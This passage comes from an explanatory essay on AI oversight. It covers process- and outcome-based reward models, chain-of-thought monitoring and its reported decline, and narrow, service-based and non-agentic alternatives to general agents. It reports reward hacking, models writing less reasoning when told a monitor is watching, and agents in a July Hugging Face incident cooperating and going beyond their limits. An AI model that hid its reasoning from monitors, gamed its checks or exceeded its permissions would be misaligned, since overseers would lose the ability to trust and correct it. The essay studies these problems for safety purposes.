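If the developer penalized the model based on the reader's objection, the model might learn to divide both numbers by 16. It might also learn to write that it had done so while still getting the answer some other way.

### Word problems and competition problems

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, while an *outcome reward model* learns only from whether the final answer is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, made an early comparison of the two approaches on primary-school word problems. It measured the share of final answers that were wrong and the trace error, which is the share of right answers whose reasoning contained a mistake, as in the sum above.

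A model trained to imitate worked solutions written by people got 22.3 per cent of final answers wrong. A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5 per cent wrong and needed far less labelling. Their reasoning differed more, with a trace error of 11.4 per cent for the first model and 19.8 per cent for the second. A developer who checked only the final answers would have missed most of this difference.

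Uesato and colleagues then added reward models, both to train the solver and to choose the best of many attempts. The lowest error rate fell from 16.8 to 12.7 per cent for final answers and from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent for traces. Reward models trained on human step labels gave similar results to those trained on answers, known as outcome reward models. The outcome reward model's scores for unfinished solutions matched human judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the answer labels used to train it. It had evidently learned to check reasoning, because sound reasoning helps to predict a right answer.

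Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used harder competition problems. Human raters labelled 800,000 lines from about 75,000 solutions as good, bad or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The process reward model learned to estimate the probability that each line was correct, and a solution's score was the product of these probabilities. If the model gave the three lines of the fraction sum 0.05, 0.98 and 0.99, the solution would score about 0.05 even though its answer was right.

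For each of 500 test problems, a separate model wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and each reward model chose one. The process reward model's choice was wrong for 21.8 per cent of problems and the outcome reward model's for 27.6 per cent. The most common answer was wrong for 30.4 per cent. Because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with matched data, using their large process reward model in place of human raters, and training on step labels still gave better results.

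Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer was also more capable. This counts against the premise that a safer method must be less capable, at least in mathematics. The method did cost money, since people had to supply 800,000 labels. The main experiment left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged, so that model could not learn to exploit the step scores.

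### Why DeepSeek did not reward steps

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to use a process reward model in training, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why it gave up. The company trained its reasoning models mainly with rules that checked final answers in mathematics and the results of running code. An early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, without any labels for individual reasoning steps.

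DeepSeek gave three reasons for abandoning step rewards. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into distinct steps. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a model to judge the steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining the model to counter this takes more resources and complicates the process. DeepSeek still found such models useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but thought the benefit in large-scale training was too small to justify the extra computation.

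Ought expected systems to game measures of outcome, while DeepSeek worried that they would game the model judging their process. Both can be right, because the risk depends on which measure is easier to game. A model can hardly game a rule that compares its result with the known correct answer, but it may get a trained judge model to rate a bad step as good. For a software agent, the outcome measure is a test suite, which is much easier to game than an answer key. DeepSeek's reasoning therefore applies better to the mathematics it was training on than to agents.

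Process reward models have remained in use, and general models have become better at judging steps in reasoning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. The score runs up to 100 and combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

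| Judge | Source of its step labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo estimation | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | human raters, from OpenAI's labels | 56.5 |
| SCAN-Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Monte Carlo estimation with noise removed | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo estimation and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | none, only a prompt | 79.3 |
| o1-mini | none, only a prompt | 87.9 |

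The table shows that a developer can now get good step judgments in mathematics by prompting an existing model. That weakens DeepSeek's complaint about labelling costs, but not its worry about reward hacking. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the judges differ in size and underlying model.

### How much data does each method need?

Theorists disagree about whether outcome labels are inherently wasteful. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with one right and one wrong choice, and the training data come from choosing at random. The right choice at any particular step appears in half the runs, even though learning from final results looks hopeless because only about one run in a million contains only right choices.

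In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that good coverage of the individual steps can be enough for learning from outcomes. The data needed then exceeds that for learning from step rewards by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps, such as its square. In the example, suppose every right choice adds 1 to the final score. A learner can compare the average score of runs that chose correctly at step 7 with the average of runs that did not. A few hundred runs are enough to distinguish the difference of 1 between these averages from the noise of the other 19 steps.

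Their result rests on three assumptions, each of which matters in practice:

- The data must cover the situations and actions that a good policy would meet. If the task pays only when all 20 choices are right, the learner needs to see step 20 after 19 right choices, which happens about once in 524,000 runs. Language models resemble this case, because their situation at each step is everything written so far, and long texts rarely repeat.
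- The outcome must equal the sum of the step rewards. The theorem therefore compares seeing the parts of a reward with seeing their total. A rater who objects to crossing out the 6s adds information that the total doesn't contain.
- Only the amount of data counts, not the computation needed to learn from it. A polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, it would be 2,500 for a 50-step task.

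Jia and colleagues also proved that an action's *advantage* can serve as a process reward that is optimal for the outcome, provided the developer can check answers or let the model finish from any step. The advantage is how much the action raises the expected result above what the policy would usually achieve. Crossing out the 6s has a positive advantage whenever it leads to 1/2 more often than the model's usual first line does.

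By contrast, Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, claims a gap of order n/log n between learning with and without supervision of the reasoning. If n is the length of the reasoning, going from 10 steps to 1,000 would multiply the gap by about 33. The gap depends on a condition called chain non-redundancy, which suggests that the intermediate steps must contain something the learner can't get from the answer. Both results can hold, because n/log n is smaller than n and so falls within the polynomial factor that Jia and colleagues allow. Learning from outcomes could therefore require thirty times as many examples, even if a theorist counts it as no harder. Whether that makes it more expensive depends on the price of each label, and answers are far cheaper to check than steps.

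Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make a different argument for process, in which the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Suppose a training set contains only 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, for which crossing out the shared digit happens to work. A model that learns this shortcut earns full reward, and a million more copies of the same fractions won't correct it. Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound for the error R on new problems:

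$$R \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta$$

Here η is the share of problems on which the shortcut holds, and δ is the minimum average loss on the rest. If the shortcut holds for 20 per cent of problems and the average loss on the rest is at least 0.5, the error stays at 0.4 or more, no matter how much data of the same kind the developer adds.

Chen and colleagues assume that the shortcut is much easier to learn than correct reasoning, and that once a model knows the shortcut, correct reasoning adds nothing to the reward on the training problems. They conclude that step rewards remove the shortcut, but this also requires that a model using it can't write steps that pass inspection. That may be true of a crude heuristic, but a fluent model could cross out the 6s in 16/64 internally and write "divide both by 16", which any judge would accept. They allow for imperfect judges as long as the judges' blind spots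 differ from the model's, but a developer would find this hard to confirm when the judges and the model learned from similar text.

### Step judgments from outcome labels

Uesato and colleagues noticed that a model trained on answers also learned something about steps. Fan and colleagues turned this into TIPS, a method that trains a model to judge steps without step labels. The model reads a problem and a solution it did not write, writes out its reasoning, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final result is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The marks earn no reward themselves, but training reinforces everything in a successful response, including the marks.

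The method works because checking steps is often the easiest way to predict the result. In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to a very large power is 1, because any positive integer to the power 0 is 1. Even before training, a small Qwen3 model detected that the solution had reversed the rule and rejected the answer. Training favours judges that detect such errors.

Fan and colleagues derive a lower bound on how much the judge's written thoughts reveal about the steps:

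$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the thoughts Z contain about the correct step labels Y beyond the judge's first impression R. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the result D given R. The second term grows as the judge's error rate P_e rises towards one half. The third is the uncertainty about D that would remain if the judge also knew every step label. Suppose the first term is 0.9 bits, the third is 0.1, and the judge errs 5 per cent of the time, which makes the second about 0.29. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.51 bits about the step labels. If the third term were 0.6 instead, this minimum would fall to about 0.01 bits.

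TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 thinking model from 60.3 to 85.2 using only 3,200 labelled solutions. A version of the Instruct model that wrote out its thoughts before labelling gained 13.9 points, while one that gave labels without thinking gained only 0.7.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where developers most need to judge individual steps. The same thinking model found the first mistake in 49.1 per cent of runs, up from 43.7 per cent. Agents often fail by leaving something out, gathering too little evidence or exploring unproductively, and in these cases no single step is clearly wrong. Such failures correspond to a large third term in the formula. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently found a shortcut to predicting results. Its predictions quickly got better, while its step judgments improved briefly and then deteriorated.

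A judge trained this way also inherits the flaws of its outcome labels. If the labels came from the program that the bookkeeping assistant fooled, the judge would learn to rate archiving transactions as acceptable.

### Leaving the chain of thought alone

OpenAI chose the opposite of process-based supervision for the reasoning that its models write before they act. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking whether its alignment methods work. The company rewards the result of the reasoning and tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training gives the model no direct incentive to write reasoning that hides a bad idea. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, from users, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up, but also to stop competitors from training on it.

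According to the talk summary in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), Korbak, then at OpenAI, gave two reasons why monitoring models' chains of thought had worked. Language models' design forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult problems, and they struggle to omit information even when told to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word, noticed the mistake, wrote "Oops" and used the word four more times. OpenAI concluded at that stage that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading the chain of thought detects misbehaviour better than watching actions alone, and that longer chains typically reveal more.

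Researchers from several AI companies and institutes had warned that this might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it a "new and fragile opportunity" in its title. In his talk, Korbak cited work by his colleague Bowen Baker suggesting that using a chain-of-thought monitor as a training reward makes the reasoning less reliable to monitor. The model can earn that reward either by thinking better or by writing more acceptable thoughts.

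By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that even without such rewards, there was a marked decline in how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when a model misbehaves. The finding appears in its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released that month, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether models could change their reasoning on instruction. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and Astra in 60.9 per cent. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no reasoning.

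Pachocki gives three general causes:

- Models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning blends with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning.
- Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better initial training has made models much more capable without any written reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

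OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) supports the last two. Models that were better at predicting text could solve more problems without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. The earlier study that The Decoder describes found that reinforcement learning reduced this control more than tenfold, so its effect evidently depends on the details.

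Design may also contribute to the decline. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its models' architecture so that they can think for longer before producing each token, which could move more of the work to where no monitor can read it. If this change explains much of the decline, OpenAI is weakening a means of control in return for capability, and could in principle reverse the decision. A decline that comes with better models regardless of design would be harder to avoid.

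Reading a model's reasoning still works. In a simulated test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra often acknowledged the limits of its task in its reasoning before going beyond them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did the same, so someone reading the reasoning could have caught both. Astra also produced about half as many serious warnings of misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if those warnings depend on what the model writes, a less readable model would produce fewer of them without behaving any better.

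An unsupervised chain of thought can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything. Pachocki warns that even if a model's thoughts generally look aligned, enough training on very hard objectives may teach it to reason its way into justifying whatever achieves the goal. A monitor would then see a seemingly sincere argument for the wrong action.

### Rewarding actions and reading thoughts

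A developer can combine process-based supervision with an unsupervised chain of thought by having a grader score each of an agent's commands, messages and edits without seeing the reasoning, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning without affecting the reward. Pachocki describes something close to this kind of grading as standard practice. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually another AI system, checks whether a model's actions fit a set of written principles, and training rewards the model accordingly. He thinks this works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. The July agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, though they broke other limits.

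Keeping thoughts and actions separate is difficult because the same model produces both. Korbak warned that developers may put indirect pressure on a chain of thought without scoring it. For example, a model that earns reward for careful-sounding messages may start to write careful-sounding thoughts. When several agents plan by messaging one another, a message is both an action and part of the reasoning, so a developer has to decide whether to grade it.

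In mathematics, the written reasoning is the work, so a process reward model used in training supervises the chain of thought by definition. Developers can avoid this by letting the model think privately and then write a clean solution for the reward model to judge. They can also use the reward model only to choose among finished solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did, although training on the chosen solutions would again put pressure on the chain of thought.

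Rewarding written reasoning does the least harm when a judge can check a step without trusting the writer, such as dividing 16 and 64 by 16 to simplify 16/64 to 1/4. A judge can't check a bookkeeping assistant's claim that it is archiving records to keep the folder tidy, and rewarding such claims would train the assistant to state whatever motives the judge approves of. Pachocki hopes to rely less on what models write by training monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity. OpenAI is still developing these monitors.

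OpenAI's rule against rewarding reasoning steps complicates the accusation that companies neglected process-based supervision to gain capability. The company was trying to preserve a means of oversight, and had this aim from its first reasoning models. But the rule covers only reasoning, so it doesn't justify rewarding an agent's actions mainly for their final result. A developer could grade those actions one by one without grading the reasoning.

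## Narrow systems and collections of services

Developers use graders and monitors to try to stop a capable agent from misusing its abilities. They could instead build a system without those abilities, such as one that can't break into a computer. Critics of general agents propose narrow systems like this, used alone or in collections that together cover as much work as a general agent.

### What makes a system narrow

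People call a system narrow because of what its developer trained it on, what it can do, or what its operator permits it to do. A system can be narrow in one of these senses and broad in the others.

| System | Training | Abilities | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Data about proteins | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Everything it can do |
| A general model instructed to serve a bank's customers | Text on nearly every subject | Translation, programming, medical advice and much else | Answering questions about accounts |
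| A coding agent confined to one folder | General text, then software tasks | Writing and running programs for almost any purpose | Changing files in that folder |

AlphaFold is narrow in its training and abilities, so its operator doesn't need a rule against sending emails. The bank's model is narrow only in its permissions. If a customer persuades it to ignore its instructions, all its other abilities become available. An agent that can write and run programs can write one that sends messages or attacks a server, so the coding agent is less narrow than it seems when software is thought of as a single field. The operating system can enforce the one-folder limit more firmly than an instruction can, unless the agent finds a flaw in the enforcement.

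A system can be trained broadly without gaining the broad abilities that matter for control. A translation program needs to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but it only turns one text into another. For control, the safest kind of narrowness is a lack of ability, since it doesn't depend on the system obeying or being securely contained. It is also the hardest kind to verify, because a test can show that a model is able to do something, but a failed test may only mean that the examiner asked in the wrong way.

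### General ability from many services

The translation example comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which contains the fullest proposal for getting general ability without a general agent. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the proposal Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service performs a task for a client, within limits on its purpose, scope of action, resources and side effects. Some services may be agents, such as one that drives a car, but no single agent has to do everything.

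Drexler summarized the argument in slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that developers can automate. Automating AI research makes AI technology improve faster and eventually supplies a service for any job, including developing new services. A collection that can always add a missing service can do the same range of work as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a single system able to do nearly any intellectual work.

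Drexler suggests a mechanism for this. Software could represent tasks and services as points in a mathematical space, with similar ones close together, and send each request to the nearest suitable service. If none is close enough, the request goes to a service that trains a new one, which takes data and computing time on first use. If that fails too, the request goes to broader services that need more resources and search for new network designs and training methods. Finding the nearest service should be quick, since an algorithm that Drexler cites can find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million points in milliseconds.

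The important feature of Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) for control is that one system does a job and another improves it. A self-improving agent would do both. For example, a development service produces a new version of a translation service, and people can test it before it replaces the old one.

*SkillNet* (2026) describes a present-day system with some of the same parts. It generates reusable skills from sources such as office documents and software projects, evaluates them, and maps which skills depend on or combine with others. But general agents can download these skills, so the collection extends what an agent can do instead of replacing the agent.

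### Designing a blood test

Suppose a health ministry wants a cheap malaria test for clinics without electricity. The example is invented, but the stages follow Drexler's outline for engineering design and his discussion of biomedical research.

| Stage | What the services do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Discuss the need and turn it into a rough concept | What the test is for and what it may cost |
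| Specification | Turn the concept into exact requirements | How many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer infections |
| Design | Generate candidates, simulate them and score them | Nothing in each cycle, though people can watch and intervene |
| Missing skill | Train a new service to predict how heat spoils a chemical | What the new service must do, and whether it has passed its tests |
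| Shortlist | Present several designs with their costs, benefits and risks | Which design to build |
| Trials | Plan experiments and analyse the results | Whether to test the device on patients |
| Use | Report failures from the clinics | Whether to approve, change or withdraw the device |

Drexler distinguishes three roles for people: participating in a process, guiding it by setting objectives and assessing results, and monitoring it for danger. Only participation necessarily slows the work. If the services generate 10,000 candidate designs and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take about 167 hours. If people instead set the requirements before the design cycle and choose from a shortlist after it, the cycle can run at full speed. Drexler makes this argument about basic AI research, and expects applications that affect the world directly to need far more human involvement.

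The shortlist gives the services a chance to manipulate the ministry. Suppose an advisory service can recommend design A, worth 10 to the ministry if adopted, or design B, worth 6. The ministry has a 50 per cent chance of adopting A if the service recommends it, but the service can argue for B so persuasively that the ministry is certain to adopt it. If training rewards the service for actual results, recommending A earns an expected 5 and recommending B earns 6. Drexler would instead reward the service for how good the result would be *if* the ministry took the advice. Recommending A then earns 10 and recommending B earns 6, so the service gains nothing by being persuasive. He warns that competition for customers may still favour services whose advice is appealing but harmful.

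None of these services has the job of getting a malaria test into clinics by whatever means work. The ministry can stop the simulator without frustrating any larger plan, and it can redirect the project by editing the specification. This makes the services easier to control than one agent that has learned to push past obstacles. But people have limited control over the content of the design, because they can choose only among the options they are shown and may not understand what they are approving.

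### Could the services become one agent?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several months of conversations with Drexler, Richard Ngo argues that the service that coordinates the others could bring back the danger. To combine services for an unfamiliar task, it would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to follow a plan until the task is done. If it had its own goals, it could use the other services to pursue them.

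Drexler replies that a group of rational agents doesn't have to behave like one rational agent. Services can compete for the same task or criticise one another's proposals, and a client can consult one without the others. Some services would be fixed functions that take an input and return an output, so they could not negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes. He accepts that agent-like behaviour might still emerge from the combination, and calls for more research on how to prevent this.

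The Hugging Face incident shows how easily AI systems can combine, since agents that OpenAI meant to isolate found one another and cooperated. It did not test Drexler's safeguards, because the agents were all working on the same benchmark and could benefit from one another's discoveries, and OpenAI had not assigned any of them to criticise the others. The incident is evidence that developers need to enforce separation between agents, since running many of them side by side does not keep them separate.

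Using one language model for every service would weaken another of his safeguards. If the designer, the simulator and the critic are the same model with different instructions, the critic is likely to miss many of the designer's mistakes. Such services would also be narrow only in what they are permitted to do.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process for the sake of efficiency. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategy or on another system's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. Someone may then merge the systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

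Drexler nevertheless doubts that competition requires it. Missile defence and financial trading reward fast automatic decisions, but strategy usually leaves time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer people excellent options to choose from. This argument is convincing for leaders who want to keep their authority, but less so for the thousands of routine approvals further down an organisation, which nobody particularly wants to keep making and which together could determine the outcome.

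### Why one system might win anyway

Ngo's broader objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He gives his own essay as an example of work that doesn't divide well. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it constantly, and he couldn't see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the text.

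Drexler points out that people already organise engineering in stages like those of the malaria project, and that putting the stages inside one opaque system doesn't remove them. Ngo accepts that a general system might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people specify or understand them, because structures that a network learns already tend to outperform those that people design. Ought worried that its process-based systems would face the same pressure from learned structures.

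Another argument for a single system is that people use mostly the same mental faculties for law, medicine and engineering. Ngo therefore expects that training those faculties once, in a system that can also pick up new tasks quickly, would be more efficient. Large language models have since strengthened this argument, because one model can translate, program and draft contracts.

Customers may find one system more convenient, but CAIS could satisfy them with a coordinating service that gives access to all the others. It would be harder to satisfy a customer who wants open-ended autonomy, such as an investor who wants an agent to find any way of making money and pursue it without further instruction. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value because services could do all the same useful work. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but it may not persuade the investor,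 who wants to avoid defining the work.

Drexler says that AI services would make general agents easier to build, and that somebody will probably build one unless actively prevented. He hopes that by then people will have very capable advisory and security services to help manage it.

### Training a narrow model from scratch

Experiments can test the claim that skills transfer. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave small neural networks an artificial task in which a hard skill depends on simpler ones. A network receives a string of zeros and ones and has to classify the number of ones in certain positions as odd or even. Each of four basic tasks uses its own four positions. The composite task uses all 16, and extra digits indicate which task applies.

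Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks together, and 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite task alone learned it within 2 billion.

The likely reason is that the basic tasks supply intermediate answers. Suppose the four groups of positions contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones. The basic answers are then odd, even, odd and odd, and three odd answers make the total, 7, odd. A network that has learned the basic tasks only has to combine four answers, while one that starts with the composite task has to find all 16 positions. Finding 15 of them doesn't help, since the last digit can still reverse the answer. A second hidden layer, which gives a network somewhere to combine the intermediate answers, also helped. With it, 27 networks succeeded, compared with 19 that had one hidden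 layer and learned more slowly.

Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and note that developers can train narrow systems directly in many fields. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need training on a wide range of text. Even where the result applies, it supports teaching a system only the simpler skills its job depends on. A model for legal work may need training on a wide range of text to understand contracts, but it is much less obvious that it needs to know how to write malware.

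### Cutting one out of a broad model

A developer can also start with a general model and remove what the job doesn't need. The usual method is *pruning*, which deletes parts of the network, followed by further training to recover lost performance. Michaud and colleagues pruned a network that had learned two separate families of the odd-or-even tasks. They measured how much deleting each neuron, one of the small units that make up a network, changed the error on the skill they wanted to keep. They then deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first.

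Accuracy on the wanted skill fell quickly, but a little extra training restored it. Part of the unwanted skill could often be recovered too. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that depended heavily on the network's random starting values. The recovery of unwanted skills matters for control because an attacker who obtained a supposedly narrow model could also retrain it.

They got a cleaner separation by training the network on the wanted skill with a penalty before pruning it. The training minimised

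$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here L is the error on the wanted skill, θ stands for the network's parameters, each group g contains one neuron's parameters, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A neuron with parameters 3 and 4 adds √(9 + 16), or 5, to the sum. Shrinking a neuron's contribution from 1 to 0 lowers the sum by as much as shrinking it from 5 to 4, so the penalty keeps shrinking a useless neuron's parameters until they reach zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

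They also compared ways of making small models for more natural tasks. Pruning a larger network to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy took fewer examples than training from scratch or *distillation*, in which a small network learns to copy a larger one's outputs. Pruning could also produce reliable networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do consistently. For predicting Python code, pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, did substantially better than the alternatives for a given amount of data. A version that had lost 80 per cent of the neurons in the relevant layers recovered its performance with more training.

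The comparison assumes that someone has already paid to build the general model. A company that takes this route must build that model first, so narrowing it protects the product's users but does nothing to control the original model inside the company.

The language-model experiment also leaves open the main safety question, which is whether a specialised model has lost its other abilities. Michaud and colleagues showed that such a model can be small, but they did not test what the pruned models could do outside Python. Deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, so the model evidently had no distinct set of Python neurons to keep. The researchers point to gradient routing, which directs different knowledge into different parts of a network during training so that a developer can delete one part later.

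A developer who removes knowledge from an agent would also have to limit its tools. An agent with web access can look up what the developer left out, and one that can download skills can acquire new procedures. Limiting the tools brings back the problem of enforcing permissions.

### Acemoglu's case for specialised applications

The economist Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, blames the recent security breaches on how AI companies train general models. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), he argues that the companies use reinforcement learning to maximise crude measures such as user approval, completed tasks and test scores, and that models therefore learn to cheat, flatter users and give wrong answers with confidence. He compares these models to a car with an impressive engine but faulty steering and brakes, and sees no compelling evidence that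 models would escape human control if they were better trained and monitored.

He also says that companies keep adjusting the parameters of one large model for coding, legal work, advanced mathematics and other tasks. He suspects that each round may fit the model too closely to that task's measure and distort its behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee, but admits that the models are too opaque to confirm this. He proposes simplifying the measures and building applications for single fields, with measures carefully suited to each.

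The complaint about measures is consistent with the cheating that OpenAI found in its own training. But specialisation doesn't prevent reward hacking. The boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points was trained on only one game. A narrow system can exploit a bad measure as readily as a broad one, though it can do less damage.

Acemoglu also acknowledges that a realistic domain-specific application would use some of a general model's capabilities. If the application merely restricts what users may ask, the underlying model keeps its other abilities. The July agents had one specialised task, exploiting software flaws, and a clear restriction on how to do it, but their abilities and behaviour went far beyond that task. Acemoglu's proposal would improve control much more if developers also removed the abilities an application doesn't need, which Michaud and colleagues found difficult.

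He also raises the political question of whose objectives the models should serve, since the interests of AI leaders differ from those of workers and people in poorer countries. *How AI Fails Us* makes the related argument that pursuing autonomous general intelligence concentrates power in an engineering elite, and recommends tools that extend human cooperation. Specialised systems might spread decision-making more widely, but a few companies could own all the systems.

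### General and specialised systems in mathematics and science

Michaud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best models for mathematics and programming could also answer questions about Roman history and cooking. This suggests that training on many tasks does not make models brittle in every respect, because if it did, the best mathematical systems should be specialists. They add that most specialised models are general models with extra training. AlphaFold, a specialised system for a particular scientific problem, is an exception.

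Acemoglu already grants that general models are powerful, so their strength in mathematics doesn't refute his main complaint. A model that can prove theorems may still not respect limits. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on legal work alone and another on law, programming and mathematics, and compare how often each cheats on the same legal tasks. If the second copy cheated more, repeated retraining would be a likely cause.

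Like mathematics, protein prediction has a reliable check on results, because AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with shapes that scientists had measured. Much scientific work has no such check. For example, nobody can quickly score the choice of which experiment to run next. Training a specialised model on a poor substitute, such as the number of papers it produces, would reward gaming that measure, just as it would with a general model.

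## Non-agentic systems

A specialised model can game the metric it is scored on, however narrow its knowledge, because it still pursues a high score. A non-agentic system could have extensive knowledge of nearly every subject but no goals, so it would have no reason to resist interruption or try to get around limits, even if it had the knowledge to do so.

### Agency, intelligence and breadth

A chess program works in one narrow field but has a goal, since it prefers winning to losing. A language model that has only learned to predict text covers nearly every field, but its training gives it no such goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, separate three "pillars" of agency:

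- *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but can't act on the world at all.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.
- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI, and his colleagues think a system can threaten human control only if it has intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning ways to act on the world. Narrow systems limit intelligence. Bengio's proposal aims to remove goal-directedness and restrict affordances without limiting intelligence.

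Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, go further and treat agency as a property independent of intelligence. They object that benchmarks for agents mix the two. An agent can complete more tasks by reasoning better or simply by trying for longer, and the score doesn't show which. They propose measuring three dimensions instead:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps to its preferences and ways of working across tasks.
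- *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions without asking anyone.
- *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

They would measure each dimension with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and control it with an "agency slider" that changes this activity:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here h is the activity at one layer of the network, v is the direction associated with a dimension such as persistence, and α is the strength of the push. A controller adjusts α until the probe's reading reaches a target between −1 and 1. The operator of a coding agent might turn persistence down so that the agent reports a locked folder instead of trying to get into it. Regulators could set limits for particular industries or a ceiling for all agents, and insurers could charge more for agents with high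 readings.

Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the sliders still need testing. For example, turning down persistence might also make an agent worse at ordinary work. They suggest that agents in critical infrastructure should have low rigidity and low independence, but high persistence for reliability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were highly persistent too, so this setting would be safe only if the limit on independence held.

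### The tool AI debate

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then takes it, whereas a tool does the same calculation and shows a person the result. Google Maps, for example, finds the fastest route and displays it to a traveller, who can ignore it. Karnofsky thought most software already worked this way and saw no reason why very capable AI could not.

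Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is an unusually easy case, because a short journey is a simple standard of success and a traveller can check the route. A tool asked for a plan to cure a disease must choose from an enormous number of plans and rule out those with unacceptable side effects. Specifying which plans are acceptable is about as hard as giving an agent a safe goal. The user may also be unable to understand the plan, and if the tool searches for the explanation that users find most satisfying, it is already optimising its effect on them.

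This objection applies mainly to a tool that selects a best plan. It is weaker against a tool that only estimates the probability of a stated event, though someone still has to decide which events to ask about.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, accepted in a 2016 essay that people could build tools but argued that agents would displace them. His argument has five steps:

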